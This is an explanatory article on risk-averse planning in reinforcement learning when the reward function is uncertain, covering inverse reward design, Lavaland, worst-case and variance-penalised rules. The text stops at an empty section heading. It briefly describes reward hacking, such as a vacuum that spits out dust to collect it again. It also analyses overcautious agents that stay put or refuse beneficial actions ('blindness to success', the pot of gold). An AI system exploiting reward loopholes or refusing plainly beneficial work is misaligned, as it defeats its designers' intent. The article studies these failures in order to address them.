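# Risk-averse planning when the reward function is uncertain: worst-case rewards, variance penalties and blindness to success

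## Planning when the reward function is uncertain

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a designer writes a reward function that scores behaviour numerically, and a program called the agent searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. The designer can get the reward function wrong or leave something out. An agent that allows for this has to plan how to earn reward without being sure what earns it. One response is risk-averse planning, in which the agent gives up some expected reward in exchange for protection in case it has misread its task.

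*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with an engineer, Alice, who is building a robot that drives to a target location. Alice expects the robot to encounter grass lawns and dirt paths, so she writes a reward function that rewards reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass where possible. This works in the places where she tests the robot. But when the robot is deployed, it encounters lava, which her reward function doesn't cover. A robot that maximises this function drives straight through the lava towards the target and burns. The grid-world version of this example is called Lavaland.

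The robot planned correctly, finding the best route under the reward function Alice wrote, the *proxy reward*. But the proxy differed from the reward function she intended, which would have included a heavy penalty for lava if she had considered it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues class this as a negative side effect, in which the proxy omits something important. They also worry about reward hacking, in which the agent exploits a loophole in the proxy, like a vacuum cleaner that spits out dust so that it can collect it again.

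Being more careful would help Alice only to a limited extent, because she would have to foresee every kind of misbehaviour in every place the robot might end up. Users find it hard and slow to state rewards precisely even when they can see all the situations, according to *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012). *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats the intended reward as too complex to write out exactly, and models it as a random variable whose value the agent doesn't know.

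### States, weights and returns

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process. A *state* describes the agent's situation at one moment, such as the map square where Alice's robot stands. In each state the agent picks an action, which leads to a next state, possibly with some randomness. A *policy* is a rule for what to do in every state. The *return* is the total reward of a plan or episode, and when outcomes are random, the usual aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return. Many authors also shrink later rewards by a constant factor per step, which doesn't affect the arguments here.

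Reward functions in this literature are often *linear*. The designer describes each state by a list of numbers, its features $\phi(s)$, and attaches a weight to each feature. The reward of a state is then the weights times the features:

$$r(s; w) = w^\top \phi(s)$$

In Lavaland the features can be as simple as four yes-or-no indicators, for target, dirt, grass and lava, and each weight is the reward for that type of square. Adding up the features along a route gives the route's *feature counts*, written $\mu$. In one experiment Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a proxy reward of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. A route that crosses six squares of dirt and two of grass on its way to the target has feature counts of 1, 6, 2 and 0, and its return is 1 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 1.2. In general the return of a policy $\pi$ is $w^\top \mu_\pi$, where $\mu_\pi$ contains expected counts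 if the outcome involves chance. The policy affects only $\mu_\pi$, and the reward function is determined by $w$, so an agent that is unsure of its reward function is unsure of $w$.

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) argue in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* that requiring the reward to be linear in its features is less restrictive than it seems, because the features can be arbitrarily complicated functions of the state. That is true, but whoever picks the features must then find ones that can express the intended reward. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, if the features in Lavaland were the red, green and blue values of each square's colour, probably no set of weights would come close to what Alice wants.

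The cautious rules also need two measures, regret and variance. *Regret* under a given reward function is the best plan's return minus the chosen plan's return. *Variance* measures how much a plan's return varies across the reward functions being considered. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, computes it by multiplying a plan's feature counts by many sampled weight vectors and taking the variance of the resulting returns. An agent can compute this variance from its own beliefs, but it can't know its actual regret, because that depends on the intended reward. An experimenter who fixed the intended reward in advance can measure the regret, as Liampas does.

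### The written reward as evidence

To be cautious about its reward function, an agent needs to know which alternatives to worry about. It would be unable to choose an action if it treated every conceivable reward function as equally plausible, but treating the proxy as certain sends it into the lava. Inverse reward design, the method in the 2017 paper, derives a sensible spread of alternatives from the proxy.

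The idea is to treat the proxy as something the designer did, in a particular context, from which the agent can infer what she wanted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with ordinary conversation. A listener who hears that some of the apples are red concludes that not all of them are, since a speaker who meant all would have said so. Likewise, the robot should ask why Alice would have chosen this reward function, given the environment she was designing for. The key assumption is that she is likely to write a given proxy to the extent that it produces behaviour that is good, by her intended reward, in the training environment. As a formula:

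$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^{*\top} \tilde\phi\right)$$

The proxy's weights are $\tilde w$, the intended weights are $w^*$, and the training environment is $\tilde M$. The vector $\tilde\phi$ holds the feature counts expected when the robot optimises $\tilde w$ in $\tilde M$. To evaluate the formula for a candidate $w^*$, one works out how the robot would behave in training with the proxy, counts the features, calculates their total reward under $w^*$, and takes the exponential.

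$\beta$ measures how good a designer Alice is. At $\beta = 0$ she picks proxies at random, so her choice carries no information. As $\beta$ grows, she gets closer to always picking the best available proxy. At $\beta = 1$, she is about 7.4 times as likely to pick one proxy over another if its training behaviour earns 2 more under the intended reward.

Bayes' rule turns this around. Starting from prior probabilities $P(w)$ over the intended weights, the agent arrives at

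$$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi\right)}{\tilde Z(w)}\, P(w)$$

which is its *posterior*, the probabilities it gives to the possible reward functions after seeing the evidence. The term $\tilde Z(w)$ adds up the same exponential over all the proxies Alice could have written, each with the behaviour it would have produced. Without it, a reward function that puts a high price on everything would look well supported simply because it rates all behaviour highly. Dividing by $\tilde Z(w)$ makes the comparison relative: did this proxy do well, by these weights, next to the other proxies on offer?

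The robot stays unsure about terrain that was missing from training, such as lava. Because the training environment has no lava, the lava entry of $\tilde\phi$ is zero for Alice's proxy and for every other proxy she might have written. The lava weight is therefore multiplied by zero in the numerator and in every term of $\tilde Z(w)$, so the likelihood of Alice's proxy is the same whether lava is worth −100, 0 or +100. If the prior treats the lava weight as independent of the others, the posterior for lava is exactly the prior. Training did include grass, and a proxy with the wrong weight for it would have produced worse routes, so the robot can learn from Alice's choice and ends up fairly sure of the weights for grass and other terrain she tested.

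The reward weight on a feature can stay uncertain even if the feature was present throughout training. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a robot with two terrain sensors that always agree in training. Moving weight from one sensor to the other doesn't change the robot's behaviour there, so the posterior doesn't identify which sensor Alice's reward was really about, and this matters once the sensors disagree. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives a more everyday example. Alice tunes a flight-shopping assistant until it picks the cheap nonstop flight she wants, and forgets to penalise overnight flights because the assistant never wrongly picked one. Her final reward function shows that the nonstop flight was the best on that list, but not how much she would pay to avoid flying at night.

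Computing the posterior takes a lot of computation because $\tilde Z(w)$ sums over all possible proxies, and each one requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. The first sums over a finite sample of proxies. The second compares routes instead of proxies, which makes the problem the same as *inverse reinforcement learning*, the inference of a reward function from demonstrations. The robot works out how the proxy would make it behave in training, then treats that behavior as if a person had demonstrated it $\beta$ times. A larger $\beta$ represents more trust in the designer.

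An agent can also infer a posterior from real demonstrations. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that an expert is more likely to take actions with higher long-run value under the expert's own reward function. They again model this with an exponential and a confidence parameter. They too find that the evidence rarely identifies a single reward function: in a small example with four states, at least three reasonable kinds of reward function explain the same expert's behavior. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, add experience from earlier tasks and human preferences between demonstrations as further sources. They call the candidate reward functions *reward hypotheses*. In practice, the agent usually represents its posterior as a finite sample of these hypotheses, and the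 rules for cautious planning take that sample as input, whatever its source.

The posterior can be wrong in ways that no planning rule can correct. If the prior gives no weight to any reward function near the intended one, the posterior will give them none either, whatever the evidence. The model of the designer's mistakes is also simple. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it does not account for systematic errors, and people who write reward functions surely make some.

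### Why expected reward ignores the spread

With a posterior in hand, the obvious plan is the one with the highest expected return, averaged over the reward hypotheses. This turns out to involve no caution at all. For a fixed policy the feature counts don't depend on which hypothesis is true, so they come out of the average:

$$\mathbb{E}_w\left[w^\top \mu_\pi\right] = \left(\mathbb{E}_w[w]\right)^\top \mu_\pi = \bar w^\top \mu_\pi$$

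The right-hand side is the return of the same policy under a single reward function with the average weights $\bar w$. Maximising expected reward over many hypotheses is therefore the same as planning with the mean reward function as though it were certain.

Ramachandran and Amir prove the result for any reward function over a finite set of states, without hand-picked features. They write a policy's values as a matrix times the list of rewards. The matrix depends only on the policy and the environment's dynamics, so value is linear in reward, and a policy's expected value equals its value under the expected rewards. They show that the same policy also minimises the expected shortfall against the best policy for whichever reward function is true. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) contains the same argument for regret averaged over the posterior.

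A robot that maximizes expected reward will therefore take the same route whether it is certain lava is worth −1 or gives even odds to −11 and +9. In Lavaland, suppose the prior for the lava weight is symmetric around zero. Training leaves that prior unchanged, so the average lava weight is still zero, the same value assumed by the robot that took its reward function literally and drove into the lava. Inference hasn't changed that decision. A prior weighted towards unfamiliar terrain being bad would keep the robot out without any risk aversion, but the protection would then come from the prior, and someone would have to justify that weighting.

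Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reject expected reward because it discards the uncertainty they had worked to compute. Mindermann and colleagues plan with the posterior mean in their experiments and focus on questions that narrow the posterior. Neither choice is a mathematical error, but the equivalence above assumes that the agent learns nothing more about its reward function while it acts. If it can ask questions or learn along the way, the spread of the posterior matters even to an agent that only maximizes expected reward, because the spread determines how much an answer is worth.

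A risk-averse agent needs a decision rule that depends on more than the mean reward. It could plan for the worst hypothesis, as in the Lavaland experiments and, more recently, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026). It could also subtract a penalty for variance, consider the average of the worst cases, or guard against regret. How much caution is appropriate depends on the job. In an example from Brown and colleagues, a self-driving car that sees an unknown object on the road should slow down or change lanes, but a vacuuming robot that sees an unfamiliar pattern on the floor can probably carry on.

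### Reward uncertainty and outcome randomness

Research on risk in reinforcement learning is older than inverse reward design, but Javed and colleagues note that earlier risk-averse methods mainly assume a known reward function and protect the agent against chance in how the environment responds. For example, a robot walking on ice may have a known reward of −10 for falling but no way to predict whether it will fall. This is *outcome randomness*, which the technical literature calls aleatoric uncertainty. *Reward uncertainty*, not knowing which reward hypothesis is true, is epistemic, meaning that it comes from missing knowledge.

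Epistemic uncertainty shrinks as information comes in, while aleatoric uncertainty remains. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. An observer learns more about the bias with every flip, but the flips remain just as random. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) makes the same distinction with arcade games. Uncertainty about which game is being played is epistemic. The random shape of the next piece in Tetris is aleatoric, because it stays random even for a player who knows the game completely.

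Both kinds contribute to the spread of possible returns, and the total variance splits cleanly between them. If $G$ is the return and $r$ the true reward function, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(G) = \mathrm{Var}_r\left(\mathbb{E}[G \mid r]\right) + \mathbb{E}_r\left[\mathrm{Var}(G \mid r)\right]$$

The first term on the right is reward uncertainty, which is how much the expected return varies across hypotheses. The second is outcome randomness, averaged over the hypotheses. *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves a similar split for the returns that neural networks predict, and finds that the variance is all epistemic with no data and all aleatoric with unlimited data.

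Uncertainty about the reward function and randomness in the reward itself can look identical over a single step. Suppose crossing a patch of lava is worth either −10 or +10, with even odds. The value might be fixed but unknown to the robot, or a fair coin might decide it afresh at each crossing. The standard deviation for one crossing is 10 in both cases. After a hundred crossings, the coin flips have largely cancelled out, and the total has a standard deviation of 100. If the value is fixed, the total is either −1,000 or +1,000, so its standard deviation is 1,000. A mistake about the reward function repeats at every step, so it doesn't even out in the long run as independent risks do. Unlike the randomness of the coin flips, though, uncertainty about a fixed value would disappear with one honest answer from Alice.

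A method built for one kind of uncertainty may not work for the other. Brown and colleagues say they see no obvious way to adapt algorithms that handle risk in the transitions so that they handle uncertainty about the reward. An agent that penalised the total variance would avoid a harmless gamble with well-understood odds as firmly as it avoids lava.

### An example with three reward hypotheses

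The main cautious rules give different results even in a small example. Suppose a robot can reach a goal by a short route that crosses two unfamiliar kinds of terrain, X and then Y. It considers three reward hypotheses equally likely. Terrain X is worth −5 under the first hypothesis and +1 under the other two. Terrain Y is worth −5 under the second and +1 under the other two. The goal is worth +6 under all three. So the robot knows that at most one terrain is bad, but not which one, or whether either is.

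The robot can also take a detour over familiar ground, which reaches the goal but loses 3 in reward on the way, or it can stay where it is and earn nothing. Every move is deterministic, so all the spread in returns comes from uncertainty about the reward function.

| Plan | Return under hypothesis 1 | Return under hypothesis 2 | Return under hypothesis 3 | Expected return | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
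| Short way | −5 + 1 + 6 = 2 | 1 − 5 + 6 = 2 | 1 + 1 + 6 = 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Detour | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The variance of the short way is the average squared distance of its three returns from their mean of 4, which is (4 + 4 + 16) / 3 = 8. Its expected return also illustrates the earlier equivalence. The average rewards are −1 for X, −1 for Y and +6 for the goal, so a robot that treated these averages as the true rewards would calculate the same total of 4. An agent that maximises expected reward takes the short way. Whether a cautious agent should give up 1 in expected return for the certain return of the detour is a matter of taste.

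In a second version of the example there is no detour, and the robot must choose between the short way and staying put. This choice hardly depends on taste for risk, because the short way returns at least 2 under every hypothesis, and the robot does better by going whichever one is true. A rule that keeps the robot where it is anyway exhibits what Liampas calls blindness to success, the neglect of behaviour that is both safe and rewarding.

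## Planning for the worst case, state by state or over the whole plan

A worst-case planner scores each plan by the lowest return it would earn under any of the agent's reward hypotheses, then picks the plan with the highest score. The agent needs a list of hypotheses worth worrying about, but it doesn't need to know whether lava is 5% or 50% likely to be deadly. This helps with terrain that was missing from training, where the posterior is just the prior.

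The rule also guarantees that, if the intended reward function is on the list, the plan's expected return under that function is at least the plan's score. Any broad spread of hypotheses includes some in which lava is terrible, so the robot stays off the lava even though Alice never thought about it.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small gridworld where one tile near the goal was never evaluated, so its reward is unknown. Under the mean reward, heading across the tile is worth 8.0 and turning away from it 5.2, so the agent crosses. When the agent subtracts two standard deviations for its uncertainty, crossing is worth only 2.7, and it goes round. With a single unknown tile, planning for the minimum reward instead would also favour going round.

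A worst-case plan depends on the limits of the planner's set of hypotheses. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives an example of planning for the worst of all the reward functions that fit an expert's demonstrations. Unless something bounds that set, every policy has some reward function that makes the objective diverge, so the rule can't rank policies. Using a finite sample from the posterior avoids the divergence, but the robot still becomes more cautious as more samples are drawn. If the lava weight follows a bell curve, the worst of 10 samples lies on average about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, and the worst of 1,000 about 3.2.

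### One minimum for the plan, or one for each step

In the appendix to their paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take a set of weights $\{w_i\}$ sampled from the posterior and give two ways to plan for the worst of them. The *whole-plan minimum* looks for the route $\xi$ whose total reward holds up best:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\; \min_{w \in \{w_i\}} w^\top \phi(\xi)$$

The *per-state minimum* picks the worst weights afresh at every step and adds up the results:

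$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi} \sum_{s_t \in \xi}\; \min_{w \in \{w_i\}} w^\top \phi(s_t)$$

The per-state version is an ordinary planning problem. The agent can compute in advance the lowest reward each square has across the sample, $r_{\min}(s) = \min_i w_i^\top \phi(s)$. This gives it one fixed reward function, which any standard planner can maximise. Such planners rely on the fact that the value of a square is its own reward plus the value of the best square to move to next, regardless of how the agent got there.

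With a whole-plan minimum, whether the robot should cross terrain Y may depend on whether it has already crossed X, because the two crossings might be harmful under the same hypothesis or under different ones. The value of a square then depends on the route taken to it, so the shortcut fails.

For this case Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point to linear programming. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, writes out the program for a finite list of reward functions $r_1, \dots, r_K$. In slightly simplified notation it is

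$$\max_{\mu,\, t}\; t \quad \text{subject to} \quad t \le \sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\, r_i(s,a) \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, K$$

Here $\mu(s,a)$ is how often the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps discounted. Further linear constraints restrict $\mu$ to frequencies that some policy could produce, so the agent can't leave a square more often than it arrives. The return under each hypothesis is linear in $\mu$, so each hypothesis adds only one constraint. The solver finds the largest guaranteed return $t$ that the constraints allow.

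The best policy under this rule sometimes has to be random. In an example from Grand-Clément, an agent chooses repeatedly between two actions. Under one reward function the first action gives a reward of 1 and the second gives 0, and under the other the rewards are swapped. An agent that always takes the same action could get no reward. An agent that flips a fair coin each time averages 0.5 per step under either function, which is the best guarantee available. Under the per-state rule, the lowest reward for each action is 0, so every policy gets the same score and the coin flip has no advantage.

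The rule assumes that the agent never sees the rewards it receives. This assumption fits Lavaland, where the robot gets no signal from the intended reward function while it drives. If the agent could instead try an action and observe its reward, the guaranteed return would rise from 5 to 9.5 with a discount factor of 0.9.

### The short way and its imagined adversary

In the example with three reward hypotheses, terrain X is worth −5 under the first hypothesis and terrain Y is worth −5 under the second. The per-state rule counts both penalties. The whole-plan rule uses the lowest of the short way's three returns, which is 2.

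| Plan | Per-state score | Whole-plan score |
|---|---|---|
| Short way | −5 − 5 + 6 = −4 | 2 |
| Detour | 3 | 3 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 |

While the detour is open, both rules choose it. When the detour closes, the whole-plan rule compares 2 with 0 and sends the robot to the goal by the short way. The per-state rule compares −4 with 0 and keeps the robot where it is, even though going is better under all three hypotheses. No hypothesis gives the short way a return of −4, which would require an imagined adversary to switch from the first hypothesis to the second while the robot was on its way.

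The per-state score is never higher than the whole-plan score, because a sum of minima can't exceed the minimum of the sums. The gap can grow with the route's length. Suppose the route crosses ten unfamiliar terrains, and each hypothesis makes at most one of them bad. The worst return is then −5 + 9 + 6 = 10, but the per-state score is −50 + 6 = −44.

The per-state rule can still be reasonable. If the robot also considered a fourth hypothesis, in which X and Y are both worth −5, the two rules would give the short way the same score of −4, and staying put would be a defensible choice. The rules differ only when the robot knows something about how the rewards of different states are related.

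### Rectangular and coupled reward sets

These two situations have names in the literature on robust Markov decision processes, in which an agent plans against the worst model in a given set. A reward set is *rectangular* if any plausible reward for one state can occur together with any plausible reward for another. If some combinations are ruled out, the set is *coupled*. The three hypotheses in the example form a coupled set because none of them makes both terrains bad.

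In *Solving Non-Rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023) prove that an agent using the state-by-state shortcut on a coupled set correctly solves a different problem, in which the coupled set is replaced by the smallest rectangular set containing it. In the example, that set has the original three members plus the missing combination, in which both terrains are worth −5, and this fourth member produces the score of −4. Gadot and colleagues expect the same to happen outside toy problems, and warn that caution based on a rectangular set could stop a self-driving car from approaching its destination.

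*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) points out that the ratio between the volumes of the two sets can grow exponentially with the number of states, and compares a ball with the cube around it. A square has only 1.27 times the area of the circle inside it, but in ten dimensions the cube has about 400 times the volume of the ball.

Gadot and colleagues work with just such a ball. They start from a nominal reward function $R_0$ and allow every reward function within a distance $\alpha$ of it, measured over all states and actions together. The worst-case return of a policy then has a simple form:

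$$\min_{R}\, \text{return}(\pi, R) = \text{return}(\pi, R_0) - \alpha\, \lVert d^\pi \rVert_q$$

where $d^\pi$ lists how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there, and the norm depends on how one measures distance. The adversary has one budget for the entire reward function and spends it where the agent spends its time, so an agent that spreads its visits loses less.

Under the coupled set with ordinary Euclidean distance, a walk over 16 different squares loses $\alpha\sqrt{16} = 4\alpha$. Under the rectangular set around the same ball, every square can lose the full $\alpha$ at once, so the walk loses $16\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, an otherwise free walk to a goal worth 6 scores 4 under the coupled set and −2 under the rectangular one, so a cautious robot would stay at home under the rectangular set.

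Coupling also did better in their experiments. In a small tabular problem, they drew 1,000 test reward functions from a distribution in which errors in different states were correlated, without telling the agent about the correlations. They compared policies by the average of the worst 5% of returns (CVaR). The policy trained against a coupled set scored better on this measure than the one trained against a rectangular set, and was less sensitive to a badly chosen $\alpha$. They also trained simulated agents on two control tasks, a car climbing out of a valley and a four-legged walker, and moved a penalised zone at test time. When the zone moved far from its training position, their method beat both ordinary training and training on varied rewards.

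Researchers often assume rectangular sets purely for computational convenience, which is easiest to excuse when the transitions (how the environment responds to actions) are uncertain. In that case, *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that the usual recursive equation typically fails once the set is coupled. Uncertain rewards are much easier to handle, as Grand-Clément explains, because the return is linear in the reward function. The linear program above doesn't require rectangularity, so in small problems where only the reward is uncertain, there is no computational reason for an agent to be pessimistic state by state.

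Large problems are harder because the agent must estimate its own visit frequencies. Gadot and colleagues train a separate function to do this. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes a simpler approach, giving the agent a bonus for spreading its visits across states. Adding this bonus exactly solves certain reward-robust problems in which an adversary can exploit the agent's behaviour across the whole state space.

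### The Lavaland experiments

Surprisingly, given all this, the per-state minimum did better when Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried both rules in Lavaland. Their training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and their test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The map generator was more likely to place squares of the same type next to each other, so terrain tended to come in patches.

The experiment had four versions. In the easiest, the robot had a yes-or-no feature for each terrain, including lava. Another version used the two terrain sensors that always agree in training. On the test maps, one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass, so a robot that relied on the first sensor would head for the lava.

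The other two versions were more realistic because they had no purpose-built lava feature. The robot received 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. In one version, Alice's proxy came from a linear regression on 1,000 sampled observations of dirt, grass and target. In the other, a classifier labelled every square as one of those three terrains, and the proxy assigned a reward to each label.

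Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared a literal planner, which maximised the proxy as written, with a cautious planner that used the posterior, and recorded the share of runs in which the robot touched lava. The cautious planner reliably avoided lava with the simple features, and did about as well with the 50 raw numbers. Both planners did much worse with the classifier, which had only three labels, none of them for lava. It had to give every lava square one of those labels, and there was a good chance that it would label at least one as a target. The paper reports the shares in bar charts without numerical values, so the size of the gains is hard to state.

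The choice of measure also prevented the experiment from detecting blindness to success. Touching lava counts against a robot, but failing to reach the target doesn't, so a robot that never left its starting square would get a perfect score. Liampas's experiments with per-state minima had a better chance of detecting this blindness because they measure regret.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran a preliminary comparison to choose their planning method. The choice between the two minima made the biggest difference, with the per-state minimum substantially more robust. They hypothesize that this is because they had only a limited sample from an approximate posterior. Under the per-state rule, a different sampled hypothesis can make each terrain bad, whereas the whole-plan rule requires a single sampled hypothesis that makes all of them bad at once.

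This can matter a lot. Suppose each of three unfamiliar terrains has a 20% posterior probability of being bad, independently of the others, and the robot draws 20 samples. There is about a 97% chance that every terrain is bad in at least one sample, but only about a 15% chance that all three are bad in the same sample. In the other 85% of cases, the whole-plan rule evaluates a route across all three terrains using no sample in which all of them are bad.

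If this explanation is right, the per-state rule did better because its excess pessimism made up for gaps in the sample. That is useful when samples are scarce, especially if the unfamiliar terrains are independent, as they are here. But it isn't evidence that the per-state rule would still do better with a good posterior. A larger sample would help the whole-plan rule by including more of the missing combinations, while the per-state rule would still allow for combinations that the evidence excludes.

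### A simulated robot in 3-D terrain

*Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to a simulated ground vehicle in a 3-D village with asphalt, grass and mud. A person drove the vehicle almost entirely on asphalt, in an area without mud, and the vehicle inferred a posterior over the three terrain weights from these demonstrations. Each weight could be −2, −1, 0 or 1, giving 64 reward hypotheses.

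Their rule sets each terrain's weight separately, and only once, at the end of training. It measures the uncertainty about a weight by its entropy, scaled so that 0 means certainty and 1 means that all values are equally likely. The robot uses the lowest possible weight if the entropy is at or above a threshold, and the posterior mean otherwise. The rule is similar to taking the per-state minimum, but it assumes the worst case only for terrain whose weight is almost completely uncertain. The robot then plans with a single reward function, which saves computation while it is moving.

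In the reported runs, though, the robot never used the worst case. Ellis and colleagues set the entropy threshold at 0.99, and the highest entropy they report is 0.981, for mud under a uniform prior. The robot therefore used posterior means, with a mud weight of −0.687 under the uniform prior and −1.253 under a prior that encoded a preference among terrains. With a threshold of 0.95, mud and grass would both have received the minimum weight of −2 under the uniform prior.

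The baseline was maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method that leaves the weight of unseen terrain at its starting value, here 0. Since grass had a weight of −0.304, a robot using this method preferred mud to grass. The table gives averages over five runs in each of three test scenarios.

| Scenario | Measure | Uniform prior | Informed prior | Standard method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
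| 1 | Share of path in mud | 20.9% | 6.2% | 31.2% |
| 1 | Path length | 335.8 | 343.4 | 327.0 |
| 2 | Share of path in mud | 0% | 0% | 17.2% |
| 2 | Path length | 436.0 | 431.0 | 267.2 |
| 3 | Share of path in mud | 0% | 0% | 89.9% |
| 3 | Path length | 454.6 | 492.6 | 465.0 |

Avoiding mud added little to the route in the first and third scenarios, but made it more than 60% longer in the second. The results are good evidence that a robot shouldn't treat unseen terrain as neutral by default, but they provide little evidence about worst-case planning. Three of the four possible weights were zero or negative, so a robot that knew nothing about mud would already expect it to be bad. Its caution came mostly from the weights that Ellis and colleagues had allowed.

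### Where zero is

Worst-case planning depends on where the zero of the reward scale lies, which makes no difference to an agent maximising expected reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain this with a choice between two actions, $a_1$ and $a_2$. Suppose we shift all the features by a constant so that those of $a_2$ are zero. Then $a_2$ earns exactly 0 under every hypothesis, while $a_1$ earns less than 0 under any hypothesis that ranks it lower. A worst-case planner will therefore pick $a_2$ unless $a_1$ is better under every hypothesis.

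Suppose $a_1$ is better than $a_2$ by 10 under one hypothesis and worse by 1 under another. If the reward for $a_2$ is set to zero under both hypotheses, the worst case for $a_1$ is −1, so the agent takes $a_2$. If the reward for $a_1$ is set to zero instead, the worst case for $a_2$ is −10, so the agent takes $a_1$, even though neither the actions nor the designer's wishes have changed.

Inference can't determine where the reward's zero lies either, because Alice's proxy is evidence about how she compares behaviours, and those comparisons don't depend on the zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that shifting all the features in training by a constant doesn't change their posterior. Someone therefore has to choose a *reference point*, a state, plan or average behaviour whose reward is zero under every hypothesis.

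The example with the short way already contains such a choice, because staying put earns 0 under all three hypotheses. If the short way were the reference point instead, the detour's returns would become 1, 1 and −5, and with both routes open the whole-plan rule would switch from the detour to the short way. When the detour is closed, the reference point can't change the whole-plan rule's answer, since taking the short way beats staying put under every hypothesis.

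Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points:

- **The initial state.** The robot's starting square is worth zero, so the robot tends to stay where it is when the hypotheses disagree widely.
- **The training feature counts.** The average features that the proxy produced in training are worth zero, so the robot falls back on behaviour that resembles its training.
- **Other trajectories.** Each hypothesis gets its own offset, $c_i = \log \int \exp(w_i^\top \phi(\xi))\, d\xi$, which grows with the amount of reward available on the map under that hypothesis. A plan then scores well if it compares well with the alternatives under every hypothesis. This is close in spirit to minimax regret, which compares each plan with the best one available.

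The training feature counts worked best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between their training and test maps, which meant the robot could usually find a route much like those it had seen before. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation. A robot in a place unlike its training maps may have no familiar behaviour available.

The problem has come up again in recent work on reward-robust learning. Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, observe that the usual reward sets contain many reward functions that rank all policies identically. They keep one function from each such group, so that the adversary searches only over differences that can affect behaviour, and report higher returns and faster training.

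A toy example from Liu and colleagues shows how much the cautious choice depends on the representative. An agent has two actions, each worth anything between 0 and 1. If the second action's reward is fixed at zero, the first ranges from −1 to 1 and the cautious choice is the second action. If the average of the two is fixed at zero, the cautious choice is to toss a coin between them. Liu and colleagues prove that their reduction leaves the best worst-case value unchanged, but the proof uses a convention that swapping one representative for another adds nothing to any policy's return, which amounts to choosing a reference point in advance.

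*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* considers every reward function that has a given correlation with the proxy, measured over the behaviour of a trusted reference policy. This is a coupled set, because one correlation constrains all the states together. Every reward function in the set gives the reference policy the same average reward. If the intended reward is in the set, any policy with a worst-case score above that average is therefore sure to improve on the reference policy. However, the correlation places no limit on rewards in situations that the reference policy never visits. The worst case there can be arbitrarily bad, which confines the agent to situations that the reference policy does visit.

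### The pot of gold

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a limitation that remains however the minimum is taken. A risk-averse robot avoids bad things like lava, but it also avoids potentially good things, "like a giant pot of gold". If neither lava nor gold came up in training, the robot has no evidence about either. Some hypotheses about the reward make the gold worthless or harmful, and a worst-case planner uses only those. Even if the gold could be worth +100 and at worst −1, the robot will leave it alone if doing so earns 0.

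This is a different failure from the one on the short way. There, the per-state rule rejected a plan that was better under every hypothesis, and taking the minimum over the whole plan fixed it. With the gold, the hypotheses do disagree, and the robot avoids it under the whole-plan rule too. The refusal is defensible, since nothing the robot knows distinguishes the gold from lava. But the robot would also refuse if the harmful hypotheses had a combined probability of one in a thousand, as long as one of them was in the sample. Worst-case planning was attractive mainly because it ignores exact probabilities, and that does the most harm here. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the remedy to lie in using the posterior to decide what to ask the designer.

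## Subtracting the variance, and what it costs in reward

*Mean-variance planning* uses the probabilities that a worst-case planner ignores. The agent works out a plan's return under every reward hypothesis, averages the results, and subtracts a coefficient $c$ times their variance:

$$\text{score}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_w\left[w^\top \mu_\pi\right] - c\,\mathrm{Var}_w\left(w^\top \mu_\pi\right)$$

Suppose the pot of gold is worth +100 with probability 0.999 and −1 otherwise. The expected return from taking it is 99.9 and the variance is about 10, so at $c = 1$ taking the gold scores about 90 and the robot takes it. If the two values are equally likely, the expected return falls to 49.5 and the variance rises to about 2,550, so the robot leaves the gold.

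The designer sets only one number, $c$. At $c = 0$ the agent maximises expected reward, and a higher $c$ makes it give up more reward to avoid plans that the hypotheses disagree about. The caution fades automatically as evidence narrows the posterior, because the variance shrinks. Drawing more samples from the posterior improves the estimate of the variance, whereas with a minimum it makes the agent steadily more cautious.

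### An exchange rate from finance

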